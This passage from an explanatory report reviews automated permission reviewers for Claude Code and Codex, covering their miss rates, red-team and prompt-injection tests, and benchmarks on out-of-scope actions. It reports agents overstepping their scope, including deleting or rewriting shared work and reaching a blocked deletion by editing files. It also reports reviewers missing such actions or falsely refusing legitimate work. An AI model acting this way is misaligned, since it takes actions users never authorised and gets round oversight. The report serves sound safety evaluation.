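The miss rates of 17% in March and 7% in August come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show that the reviewer improved. In the 52 real cases from March, an agent was trying to help and went too far. The August cases were attacks that Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted into coding sessions to find the reviewer's weaknesses. A malicious upload may be easier to recognize than an overly thorough cleanup, and in March the reviewer did miss fewer of the synthetic attempts to send data outside. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use.

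Each figure also has its own problems. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The 7% partly reflects attacks that Apollo had already shown to Anthropic. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its original miss rate on these attacks was also 12%, its new rate would be just under 8%.

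Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with approval switched off, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the reviewer.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for Claude Code users on August 14. The change applied to new sessions on individual and Team plans, and people who had chosen another default kept it. According to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan.

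On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Many people use those apps for work other than programming, but Anthropic's published safety data come only from Claude Code. Those data don't show how often the reviewer would miss an unwanted email or purchase.

OpenAI released its equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026, though its documentation from that spring still listed the user as the default reviewer. Auto-review examines only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 that needed review. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

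Codex's reviewer is given more information than Claude Code's, including tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only commands to look things up. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

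Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Users' approvals are a doubtful standard of correctness because people approve so readily, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been actions that users should have refused.

### Requests that leave out the limits

These reviewers do much worse when a request doesn't specify how far the agent may go. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and deleting old branches. Each request has a clear goal but is deliberately unclear about the targets, the extent of the changes or the risk. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4%).

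One reason was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the reviewer never checks. When the usual deletion command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say this reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

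In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' software reviewers approved 54 to 93% of out-of-scope actions and were not significantly more likely to block these actions than authorized ones.

However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

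| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False refusals, original request | False refusals, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits raised d′ from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5. It helped the agents even more: when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Users would have to think of the limits in advance, and those who wrote rules in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask".

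The missing limits don't fully justify the reviewers' failure to block. Under Anthropic's own standard, uncertainty about the target is a reason to block. For example, that standard would stop an agent from deleting shared branches after a user said "clean up old branches". But Claude Code's reviewer already blocked more than a third of authorized actions on these tasks, so making it stricter would stop even more legitimate work. Asking the user which files are theirs before the agent starts would avoid that trade-off.

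### Judging danger and judging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite history on a shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

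Codex's reviewer made a different mistake in Yang and colleagues' tests. When the limits were stated, it often identified an action as unauthorized but approved it anyway. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

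This is close to the intended policy. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve actions that are either low-risk or sufficiently authorized by the user, so a low-risk action that nobody requested can run without a prompt. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent serious harm, but it won't help someone who objects to extra files or an edited README. It may partly explain why Anthropic's reviewer stopped so few of the out-of-scope calls in *Options, Not Clicks*.

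A reviewer may also need facts from outside the conversation to judge consent. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) has 142 tasks, each in two versions with different correct decisions. In 140 of these pairs, the starting text is identical and the difference appears only in records that the agent has to look up. A reviewer that uses only the starting text and always makes the same decision for the same text can't be right about both versions.

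Yang and colleagues found the same problem when agents canceled computing jobs by number. Even with the limits stated, models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see earlier tool results, compared with 4% when they could. Showing those results to Claude Code's reviewer would improve its judgment of scope but expose it to prompt injection. Supplying selected facts, as Anthropic now does for code repositories, is a sensible compromise, though someone has to predict which facts will matter.

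### Losing track of what the agent did

People who approve fewer actions also see fewer of them. A user who gets three prompts in 10,000 actions may have little idea what led to each one, which makes the action harder to judge. Users may also have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that people using auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, although those who adopted it may already have been more enthusiastic users.

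Manual approval doesn't guarantee that people keep track of what an agent is doing. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so they can't have been following closely. Software can keep a record without interrupting anyone. Codex saves transcripts of its reviews and lists recent refusals, and a summary of changed files could reveal an unrequested edit that the user never had to approve.

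A record is most useful when the user can still reverse the action. No published experiment appears to compare how well people understand an agent's work under automated review versus manual approval.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could also reduce prompts by learning what each person usually permits. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea for personal data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what information it could share with tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. Each person considered 20 tasks, many requiring several decisions. Participants could allow or refuse sharing permanently or just once.

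The predictor combined two methods. A language model read the person's earlier decisions, along with their age range, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program found people who had made similar decisions and used their choices as a guide.

| Earlier tasks available | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

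People gave permission in 69.3% of the decisions tested, so a program that always granted it would have been slightly more accurate than the predictions made without any history, though it would have shared everything people wanted to withhold. The test also included only decisions marked "always" or "never", leaving out the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which were probably harder to predict.

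When the predictor acted only on its most confident answers, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those answers covered just 26% of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest. The predictor did poorly on some sensitive data, with 59.1% accuracy for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. It mostly erred by refusing to share data that people would have shared, which is safer than the opposite mistake but could prevent a task from being finished. It also did poorly with people whose choices varied. It was right 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

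A predictor can learn people's mistakes as well as their preferences. When participants wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues appear to have left unneeded data out of the prediction test, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the predictor would catch requests for it.

It is also unclear how the predictor would handle a request unlike any it has seen. The program that compares users can't make predictions about a type of data that nobody has considered. The language model will still answer, but it has to reason from whatever seems most similar. Wu and colleagues tested it on new tasks, but these came from the same eight areas of life and used the same 21 tools as the earlier ones. If an agent asked to forward a whole mailbox to an unknown address, the model might treat this like the routine email permissions the user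 had always granted.

Sending uncertain predictions to the user would help only if the model were less confident about unusual requests. A safer rule would be to ask the user about the first request involving any new type of data, recipient or action, however confident the prediction. After a few weeks of use, this rule should produce few prompts, each about something the user hadn't already approved many times. It would still miss a bad request if the types of data, recipient and action were all familiar.
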